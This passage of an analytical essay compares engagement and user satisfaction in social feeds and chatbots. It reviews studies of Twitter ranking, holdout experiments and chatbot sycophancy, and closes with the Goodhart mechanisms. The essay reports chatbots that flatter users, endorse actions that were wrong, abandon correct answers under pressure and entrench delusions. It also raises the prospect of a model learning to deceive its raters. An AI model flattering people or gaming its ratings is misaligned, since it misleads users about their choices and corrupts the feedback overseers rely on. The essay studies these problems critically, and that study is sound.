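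The woman with the unsound business plan would probably respond to criticism from the chatbot by asking a question or two and closing the window. If the chatbot praised the plan, she might spend the evening discussing names, logos and shop fittings. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations would therefore learn to praise the plan, even if nobody rated its answers.

Counting visits can indicate satisfaction better than counting messages. Suppose one chatbot solves a typical problem in two messages, so each user brings it four problems a week. Another takes six messages, so each user brings it two problems a week. The slower chatbot receives more messages per user each week (12 versus 8), but the faster one gets twice as many visits.

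### What Twitter users said about their feeds

The model shows that engagement and satisfaction can diverge, but not how often they do. The best-known direct test is a February 2023 audit of Twitter. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

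The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that the engagement-based feed scored higher.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
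| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users wanted the tweets in the engagement-based feed only slightly more than the most recent ones, and they wanted its political tweets less. Yet the ranking had a large effect on how much they used Twitter. Cunningham and colleagues report that people whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The two results measure different things, but someone who knew only the usage result would expect users to like the ranked tweets much more than they said they did. The engagement-based feed also made readers both angrier and happier, so even its effect on how satisfied they felt is unclear.

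Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by how much the user said they wanted to see them. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, and it made readers happier. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side. The feed also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side than the engagement-based one, but about as many on the other side. Ranking by stated preference may therefore reinforce people's existing views.

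Part of that result may come from the small pool of tweets. About half of them had been selected for engagement, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents for users to approve of. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side.

X has since changed the ranking system that the audit studied, and the audit measured people's reactions to single tweets, not the effects of using a feed for months. Two later field experiments help with the second limitation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement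 by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on well-being. This comparison included only about 1,200 people, too few to rule out a small effect.

The experiment also weakens the Twitter audit's main comparison. People who switched to the algorithm began following accounts it had shown them and kept following those accounts after switching it off. A chronological feed therefore partly reflects what an algorithm recommended earlier, as Milli and colleagues had acknowledged.

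*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on their computers, but not on their phones. The rankings were meant to reduce hostility between Republicans and Democrats, which they did slightly. On average, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

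Users' reports of their experience got slightly worse overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their well-being did not change. If engagement tracked satisfaction, one might expect these reports to be mixed, as engagement was. Most of the decline came from two of the five rankings, one that added news stories and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. These averages don't show that the people who spent longer on X were the ones who enjoyed it less. But time spent on X rose, so its usual feed was not the one that kept people there longest, and a platform can't assume that its current ranking already shows users what they most want to see.

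### Experiments that changed sign

Companies usually test a change to their ranking for a week or two before deciding whether to launch it. Some also run holdout experiments, which keep a random group of users on a different version for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues collected several of these experiments, which show that a short test can misjudge a change's long-term effect even on engagement.

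For one group of users, Facebook removed some of its ranking's quality rules, mainly those that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube ran the opposite experiment by demoting tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout group.

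A likely explanation is that people take time to learn what a platform is like. A misleading headline gets a click today, and the reader starts opening the app less often only after many disappointments. Suppose a change makes each visit 5% longer but reduces the number of visits by 1% a month. After one month, total time is up by about 4%, so a team relying on a short test would launch the change. By the fifth month, total time is below where it started, and it keeps falling.

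The strongest evidence for engagement-based ranking comes from long experiments in which platforms put some people on a roughly chronological feed. Those people used the platform less, and the drop often grew over time. In one Facebook experiment, time spent was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In a later one, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that such users also came back less often, even after months or years. However, the ranked feeds in these comparisons also included quality rules. The results show that ranking brings people back, which is evidence of satisfaction only if people return because they are satisfied.

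### The case for retention

A return visit is probably a better sign of satisfaction than another minute of watching. Users in the middle of a session may watch the next video on impulse, but by the time they decide whether to open the app the next day, they have had time to think about how the session went. In the model, only the reflective self decides whether to return.

Retention, measured by counting active users, can therefore reveal a problem that average session length hides. Suppose v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, as before, but the value of users' time elsewhere, W, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. When p is 0, everyone visits and sessions last 10 items. When p is 0.8, sessions last 14 items, but only the 57% of users with a W below about 1.07 still visit. Average session length rises by 40%, but the average number of items seen per person, including those who stay away, falls from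 10 to 8.

According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a lot of engagement for more daily users. But retention responds slowly and depends on everything a user saw, so it is hard to tell which post brought them back. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought that actions that took more effort or intention, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were usually better signs that someone would return. They did not agree on how to work out the best weights for different actions.

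In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users of a video feed directly how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, were better than engagement at predicting whether people came back the next day, and better than answers about whether the video was worth their time. When the team added predictions of these answers to the ranking, both retention and engagement improved in a 14-day test.

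That test was much shorter than the experiments in which effects changed sign. The question also measures what people expect to do, not whether they will be glad they did it. A smoker trying to quit could truthfully answer that he is very likely to buy another packet.

### Habit and other reasons to return

The smoker's case is the main weakness of retention. In the model, the user's reflective self can stay away whenever a visit would do her more harm than good, but many people open an app without deciding to. If p rises to 0.9, sessions last 19 items and each visit has a utility of −4, so the user in the model would quit. A user who opens the app out of habit whenever she waits for a bus would keep coming back and lose 4 each time, and her retention would wrongly suggest that she was one of the platform's most satisfied users. The same would be true of Parfit's addict, who wakes up every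 morning wanting another dose.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out how past use changes later behaviour, as it does in addiction. Habitual use may be common enough for this omission to matter. *Bonsai* (2025), which presents a tool for building one's own social media feed, cites an estimate that about one in four people worldwide show signs of problematic or addictive social media use. It also cites experiments in which people reported better well-being after leaving social media. If people returned only because their visits made them better off, leaving should have made them feel worse.

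People also return for reasons that have little to do with the service. A teenager may stay on an app she dislikes because her friends are there, and a pupil has to use whichever tutoring chatbot the school has bought. Platforms can try to separate habit from satisfaction by checking whether people keep returning after notifications and autoplay are turned off, or by asking regular users whether they would like to visit less. (A later section looks at the part that return rates played in the launch of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.)

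Some services succeed when their users leave, so continued use doesn't always show that a service has helped. A person who has found a partner stops using a dating app, and a pupil who has learned algebra no longer needs a tutor. If a chatbot tells a woman that her business plan is unsound, she may have nothing more to ask about it. If it praises the plan, she could come back every day for months with questions about leases, suppliers and staff until she runs out of money.

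## Evidence that satisfied users are not always better off

To find out whether satisfied users are better off, researchers have to measure satisfaction and benefit separately. A few have done so in medicine, teaching and AI, and found that people can prefer the option that serves them worse. Their results don't show that pleasing people usually harms them.

### What benefit is and how to measure it

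A user's benefit from a system is the difference between two outcomes:

benefit = Y(system) − Y(alternative)

where Y(system) is how well things go for her with the system, and Y(alternative) is how well they would have gone otherwise. The result depends on the alternative. If the woman with the unsound business plan would have shown it to an accountant who spotted the flaw, the chatbot's praise costs her her savings. If she would have gone ahead without asking anyone, the praise changes little and its benefit is about zero. Criticism would have saved her money in that case, so praise is still the worse answer.

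Nobody can observe how the same person fares both with and without the system, because she either uses it or doesn't. Researchers get around this by randomly assigning people to two versions and comparing the average outcomes. They must measure something other than the user's opinion of the system, such as an exam mark, the time a task took or whether a patient survived. They can do this without settling what is ultimately good for people, since nearly everyone agrees that, other things being equal, it is better to survive, to learn what one came to learn and to keep one's savings.

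The strongest evidence that satisfied users are not always better off would be an experiment in which people preferred the version of an AI system that left them worse off. The evidence would be weaker if they preferred one version but both led to the same outcomes, or if they were equally satisfied with both but one was much worse for them.

### Patients, students and programmers

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) followed about 52,000 American adults who had rated their doctors in a national survey. The most satisfied quarter later spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. Among the patients whose survival the researchers could track, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying over the next few years. One possible explanation is that some doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and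 drugs.

Another possible explanation is that illness causes both the satisfaction and the deaths. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are chronically ill. The ill patients see their doctors often and come to like them, so 60% are satisfied, compared with 40% of the healthy ones. Over the next few years, 10% of the ill patients and 2% of the healthy ones die, regardless of how satisfied they were. Of the 500 satisfied patients, 300 are ill and 34 die. Of the 500 dissatisfied patients, 200 are ill and 26 die. The satisfied patients are 31% more likely to die, although satisfaction caused none of the deaths. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for patients' health and chronic diseases, but survey questions measure illness crudely, so some of the difference in health between the groups probably remained. Their study is a good reason not to treat satisfaction scores as proof of good care,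 but it is weak evidence that satisfying patients increases their risk of death.

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. It randomly assigned physics students at Harvard to one of two classes on the same material. In one, an experienced instructor gave a polished lecture. In the other, students struggled with the problems in small groups before the instructor explained them. The groups then swapped for the next topic. Students scored roughly half a standard deviation higher on a test after the group work, but they enjoyed the lecture more and felt they had learned more from it. A clear explanation is easy to follow, and students mistook that ease for understanding. A pupil who prefers a tutoring chatbot's plain answers to its hints may be making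 the same mistake.

Experienced professionals can also misjudge whether a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a trial in which 16 programmers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

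That slowdown is no longer a guide to how AI tools affect programming speed. In early 2026 METR reported that newer data suggested a speed-up, though it considered the data unreliable because many programmers had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The difference between how much time the programmers thought AI saved and the measured effect is the more lasting result. They were wrong by about 39 percentage points about something as simple as time, on work they had just done. They were not necessarily worse off, since some may have found working with AI less tiring and thought that worth the extra time.

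### How often chatbots take the user's side

With chatbots, most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
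- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document.

The researchers then measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a case in which a visitor to a park without bins had hung rubbish on a tree. The most popular human reply was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o's reply described the visitor's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

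The paper's headline figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. The differences for the three sets of messages are 48, 51 and 47, and their mean is about 49. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that rate, and The Decoder gives the range as 38 to 55 percentage points. The average difference on these requests is 48 points, which puts the models at about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 49% would put them at about 58%.

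On that reading, the gap is much larger than the headline figure, but it isn't a clean comparison with people. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked posts that the forum had condemned. For the harmful acts, the paper gives the models' rate of 47% without a human rate for comparison. On the advice requests, the calculation leaves out responses that took no clear side, and for the median model it used only 885 of the 3,027. A chatbot that usually stayed neutral but praised the user in most of the remaining cases would therefore get a high score. However, Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted responses in other ways and used crowdworkers' judgements of the Reddit disputes.

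On the Reddit posts, a Gemini model sided with the user in 18% of cases and a Qwen model in 79%. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and some newer models may flatter less. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its Claude models but has not disappeared.

### What flattery did to people in disputes

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to approve or disapprove of what they had done.

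The table shows how much higher or lower the people who received approval scored, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
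| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants' messages to the other person in the dispute showed the same effect. 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The approving responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

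Two obvious remedies, using a neutral tone and telling people that a reply came from an AI, did not reduce the effect of flattery. The first experiment compared a warm, chatty style with a neutral one, and the style made no difference to how right people felt. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more and rated the same words more highly, but the flattery swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

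It is harder to say whether the flattery left anyone worse off. The evidence that it did is fairly good for the imagined disputes. If the forum was right, the approving reply made people more confident of something false, and they still rated it higher. But no independent person judged the participants' own disputes, and the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured people's intentions a few minutes later, not whether they apologised or which friendships survived. An apology is also partly for the other person's sake, and the user gains from apologising mainly if she cares about the relationship.

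The chatbots' instructions also complicate the findings. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, under the same title), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The second chatbot was not an honest adviser, because it was instructed to condemn even blameless users. Users may have rated it lower partly because they understandably disliked being criticised when they had done nothing wrong.

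The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. When people discussed their own disputes, those with the disapproving chatbot rated how right they were at about 4.2 on average, and those with the approving one at about 5.2. Most of that gap came from disapproval if people who had talked to nobody would have said 5.0, but from approval if they would have said 4.4. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also checked that their approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial ones did, so that half of the comparison is realistic.

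### A more accurate assistant with lower ratings

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included an ordinary chatbot among four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions about its manner. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, disagree when it had reason to and stay respectful. A mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons to agree and criticised gently, and a strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy.

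On ordinary exam-style questions, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%. They differed when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. An AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5 without knowing which version had helped.

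| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version (5-point scale) | Improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | +0.34 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.24 |

The version that best resisted pressure satisfied users the least. Two other versions satisfied users about equally, although one gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure and the other kept most of them. Users had little chance to catch either version in a mistake, because a debate about the working week has no set of correct answers to check against.

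The objective version's manner may have made it less satisfying. Participants also found it less respectful than the strongly sycophantic version, at 3.66 against 4.47 out of 5, despite its instructions. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed tone and agreement together, so it is impossible to tell whether participants minded the tone or the disagreement. If the tone was the problem, developers could make an accurate chatbot as pleasant as a flattering one. If people dislike disagreement however kindly a chatbot puts it, an accurate chatbot will satisfy them somewhat less.

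One possible benefit of the less satisfying version is that people ended up less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. This is only a benefit for people who were too sure of themselves, since losing confidence is bad for someone who was right. The evidence is a little shaky, because the test across all four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of outcomes. People changed their opinions about equally often with every version, in roughly 37% of discussions.

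People who wrote emails with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, against 9 with the ordinary one, but their final emails were not detectably better. The 95% confidence interval for the objective version's advantage runs from −0.13 to +0.18 points. The average email improved by only 0.30 points, so the data are still consistent with an advantage of more than half the typical improvement, or with a small disadvantage. Different people took part in the two studies, so nobody knows whether those who wrote emails with the objective version were dissatisfied with it. Naveed and Fain have shown that a more accurate chatbot can be less satisfying, but not that it helped its users more.

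Other experiments have found harm. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2026), which Naveed and Fain cite, found that sycophantic help kept novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. Rathje and colleagues found that people who talked about politics with a sycophantic chatbot came away with more extreme and more certain views. Yet in Coelho and Hale's international survey of what people expect of AI, truthfulness came up more often than any other value. People can sincerely want a truthful chatbot and still enjoy the conversation less when the truth is unwelcome.

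### How people rated risky conversations with Claude

In all these experiments, researchers chose which chatbot people used and usually what they talked about. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations that people had started for their own reasons with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could distort one of three things:

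- **Beliefs**, as when Claude confirms a user's suspicion that the neighbours are spying on him.
- **Value judgements**, as when a user asks whether she is a good person and adopts Claude's verdict as her own.
- **Actions**, as when Claude writes a break-up message and the user sends it word for word.

The researchers used AI classifiers, checked against human labels, to rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic estimates that severe potential occurred in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

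Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. About 80% of the ratings were thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions all had higher approval rates than that. The pattern was the same across topics, so it didn't arise only because people give higher ratings when they discuss certain subjects, such as relationships.

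In some conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. Users had sent messages that Claude drafted for partners or relatives, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Approval was well below the overall rate when Claude appeared to have distorted users' actions or value judgements, but above it when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Some people in this second group had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of these beliefs, and most showed no regret. People find out when a message they sent backfires, but a false belief still seems true to them.

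The low approval for distorted actions and value judgements is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifiers often detected these harms because the user expressed regret, and users who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. They would miss anyone who regretted sending a message but never told Claude.

The high approval for risky conversations may also have a more innocent explanation, since potential harm isn't actual harm. For another part of the study, Sharma and colleagues wrote test conversations and had an AI grader label possible responses. In one conversation, a user who has a report due and hasn't eaten lunch by early afternoon begs the chatbot to decide what to do next. The grader labelled a response that told the user to stop and eat as supporting disempowerment, but not one that gave much the same advice and ended by asking what sounded doable. Someone who approved of the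 first response would hardly be making a mistake. Sharma and colleagues note that the approval ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

The data are also limited because people chose whether to leave a rating, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who go to a chatbot for reassurance may tend to give high ratings whatever the answer.

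Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of thumbs-up among user ratings of Claude rose from 75.7% to 83.7%. Over roughly the same period, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations. A company that judged its chatbot only by approval would have seen steady improvement and missed this increase. Neither trend necessarily caused the other. Claude improved in the meantime, the people leaving ratings may have changed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

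### Comfort as a benefit

A comforting answer can be good for someone even if it teaches them nothing. Any theory of well-being that gives weight to pleasure must count relief from distress as a benefit, but researchers have mostly measured other outcomes, such as willingness to apologise or accuracy under pressure. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, acknowledges that people who talk to chatbots about their mental health experience kind, validating replies as positive.

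The value of a comforting answer depends on what else the answer affects. Suppose a man whose father has just died asks a chatbot whether he should have visited more often. He can no longer change how often he visited, so a gentle answer relieves him and does little harm. Another man asks the same question while his father is alive and hurt by his absence. The same answer relieves him too, and both men might give it five stars, but it may deprive the second man and his father of visits they could still have.

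The relief may not last either. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, neither of which found lasting benefits for psychological health or well-being. The title of the second reports that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that "it does not improve their well-being". Making a bad evening easier still has value, which a trial that measures well-being weeks later would miss. But these trials are evidence against the idea that flattery makes people happier by enough to outweigh its harms.

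For a few people the comfort itself may be dangerous. *Characterizing the spiral* suggests that the feeling of being understood can entrench a delusion regardless of what the chatbot is agreeing with. Vulnerable users are not a negligible group. About 1 in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Independent judgement isn't always the priority for people in that state, and Sharma and colleagues hold that a chatbot should put immediate safety first. (Whether it may refuse comfort to a user who asks for it is a question about paternalism, which a later section takes up.)

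### Short conversations and what users notice

Most of the chatbot experiments were brief. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study had eight rounds of chat about their own disputes, and those in Naveed and Fain's averaged between three and four exchanges per discussion. A one-point difference on a seven-point scale, measured minutes after a chat, could disappear by the next morning, but it could also determine whether someone calls her sister that evening.

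Longer use could make matters better or worse. People may learn to give less weight to approval from a chatbot that likes everything. When Deslauriers and colleagues explained early in a later physics course why hard thinking feels unproductive, many students came to think better of the group work, which suggests that this kind of learning is possible. But people who get used to approval may stop asking anyone who might disagree. The return rates in the table above weakly suggest this, though they record only what people said they would do.

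The effect of flattery depends largely on whether users notice it, which some researchers say the field has neglected. Most studies measure how a model behaves and what happens to its users. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* argues that students decide how far to rely on an AI tutor by how it seems to them, regardless of its benchmark scores. The study introduces a questionnaire to measure how sycophantic a tutor seems to its students. Students who found their tutor more sycophantic reported less control over their own studying, more dependence on AI and less autonomy, while those who felt challenged by it reported the opposite. These are only associations, and students who already relied on the tutor may have given it more chances to flatter them.

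Users can't report flattery they don't notice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats used words such as "objective" and "fair" for their chatbot about equally often whether its instructions were to approve of them or to disapprove. In the experiment that varied the supposed author of the reply, flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. A questionnaire about perceived sycophancy would therefore tend to miss the people whom sycophancy influences most.

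### Where satisfaction is a poor guide

The evidence shows that users can be satisfied without being better off, but it gives only a rough idea of how often this happens. Anthropic found no meaningful potential for disempowerment in the vast majority of conversations with Claude. The share with such potential was close to zero for software development, about 5.6% for health and wellness, and about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle. Programmers can run their code to see whether it works, but someone who asks whether her partner is manipulative has no such test and may badly want a particular answer.

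Ratings can therefore be accurate overall and still fail in the conversations where advice matters most. Suppose that in 95 of every 100 conversations, users give the higher rating to the answer that helps them more, and that in the other five they prefer flattery that harms them. A developer who checked the ratings against users' actual benefit would find them 95% accurate, but a chatbot that always gave the higher-rated answer would harm the user in each of the other five conversations.

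## What happens when a satisfaction score is optimised

Users may rate the better answer higher in 95 conversations out of 100, but that figure describes only the answers they have seen so far. Training changes which answers they see. It favours whatever scores highest, including answers that users rate highly by mistake, so misleading ratings can matter more as optimisation continues, even if nobody's opinions change.

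### Why a good measure can be a bad target

For example, users of an imaginary chatbot rate 99% of its possible answers in exact order of benefit, and the benefit of these answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are flattery, which users rate above everything else but which has a benefit of −2. Someone who only monitors this chatbot can rely on the ratings, because they are wrong about just one answer in a hundred.

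Now the developer has the chatbot write several answers to each question and send only the highest-rated one, a method known as best-of-n sampling.

| Answers written | Chance that the user gets flattery | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.20 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | −2.00 |

Sending users the highest-rated of ten answers helps them a great deal, but sending the highest-rated of a hundred leaves them worse off than sending the first answer. The average rating rises with the number of answers compared, so a developer who watched only the ratings would keep adding more.

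*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These mechanisms often occur together.

### Regressional Goodhart: selecting for luck

Any proxy that contains error produces regressional Goodhart. The option with the highest score is usually good, but error has usually raised its score too. If a platform promotes the video with the highest predicted survey score, viewers will probably like it less than the platform predicted.

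The size of the disappointment is easy to work out when the proxy P and the target T both follow a bell curve. Put both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

T = ρP + √(1 − ρ²)·U

where U is everything about the target that the proxy misses. U also averages 0 and is independent of P, so choosing an option for its high P has no effect on U on average. An option that scores x on the proxy therefore has an expected target of

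E[T | P = x] = ρx

The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. One platform reported that the correlation (ρ) between its predicted and real survey answers was usually 0.2. If a proxy has that correlation with the target, the option that scores highest on the proxy out of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy but only about 0.5 above it on the target, compared with 2.5 if the option were chosen by the target itself.

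Searching more options still helps in this case, but with diminishing returns. Even the highest-scoring of a million options gains only about 0.97 on the target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests correcting the overestimate with Bayes' rule, and for that reason describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat. A platform that knows ρ can predict 0.5 instead of 2.5 and no longer overestimate on average, but it will still choose the same video.

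The bell curve matters a lot because optimisation can do harm when extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the proxy and the goal can then be negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. The imaginary chatbot has a similar problem, because its rare errors are large enough to outscore every honest answer.

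### Extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose w encouraging remarks in a reply have a benefit of 4w − w², and the training data contain only replies with no such remarks or one. Their benefits are 0 and 3, so a linear model would fit these data by adding 3 for every remark. It would predict a benefit of 15 for a reply with five remarks, but the true benefit is −5. The model fits its training data perfectly, but a chatbot optimised to maximise its predictions will write replies with many remarks, for which those predictions are wrong.

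Manheim and Garrabrant describe a second version, in which the relationship changes beyond some point. A user might take a little praise as encouragement but start to distrust a chatbot that praises everything.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. People who find a chatbot useful tend to return every day, so daily visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness. If the developer starts sending a notification every morning, visits rise but the chatbot is no more useful than before. Visits also become a worse measure of usefulness, because the notifications now prompt many of them. The original correlation was real, and the developer could have kept relying on it by observing visits without trying to raise them. Manheim and Garrabrant compare the most direct version to a teacher who changes pupils' grades without improving their learning.

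In adversarial Goodhart, somebody else exploits the proxy for their own ends. Once video makers learn that a platform rewards videos with five-star survey ratings, some will ask viewers for five stars or make videos designed to score well on the survey. The usual example is the cobra effect. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to kill. A chatbot could also be the adversary if it learned to deceive the people who rate it, as the next section discusses.

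The woman with the unsound business plan doesn't fit neatly into any of the four types, because her satisfaction was a poor measure of her interests even before optimisation. Optimisation then widens the gap through regressional and extremal errors, by favouring the warmest and most confident praise.

### What happens to things the objective leaves out

A satisfaction score may also leave out things that users care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this must eventually do harm. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, such as the diversity of a feed. It rests on these assumptions:

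1. The person's utility U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources. Only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is continuous and rises with every attribute.
3. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ.
4. The system maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them.
5. It keeps improving the proxy towards the highest value possible.

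By their first theorem, if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the score includes.

That need not be a disaster, since an omitted attribute might not matter much. The second theorem gives the condition for disaster. Suppose that for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the person stays at least that well off. Then, whichever attribute is omitted, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails.

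Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Diversity would be about as hard to measure as engagement quality, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table shows one possible path, with a starting point chosen for illustration and a minimum of 0 for every attribute.

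| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, both the proxy and utility rise, because revenue and engagement quality had been neglected in the feed. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls below its starting level. The loss is modest only because no attribute can go below 0.

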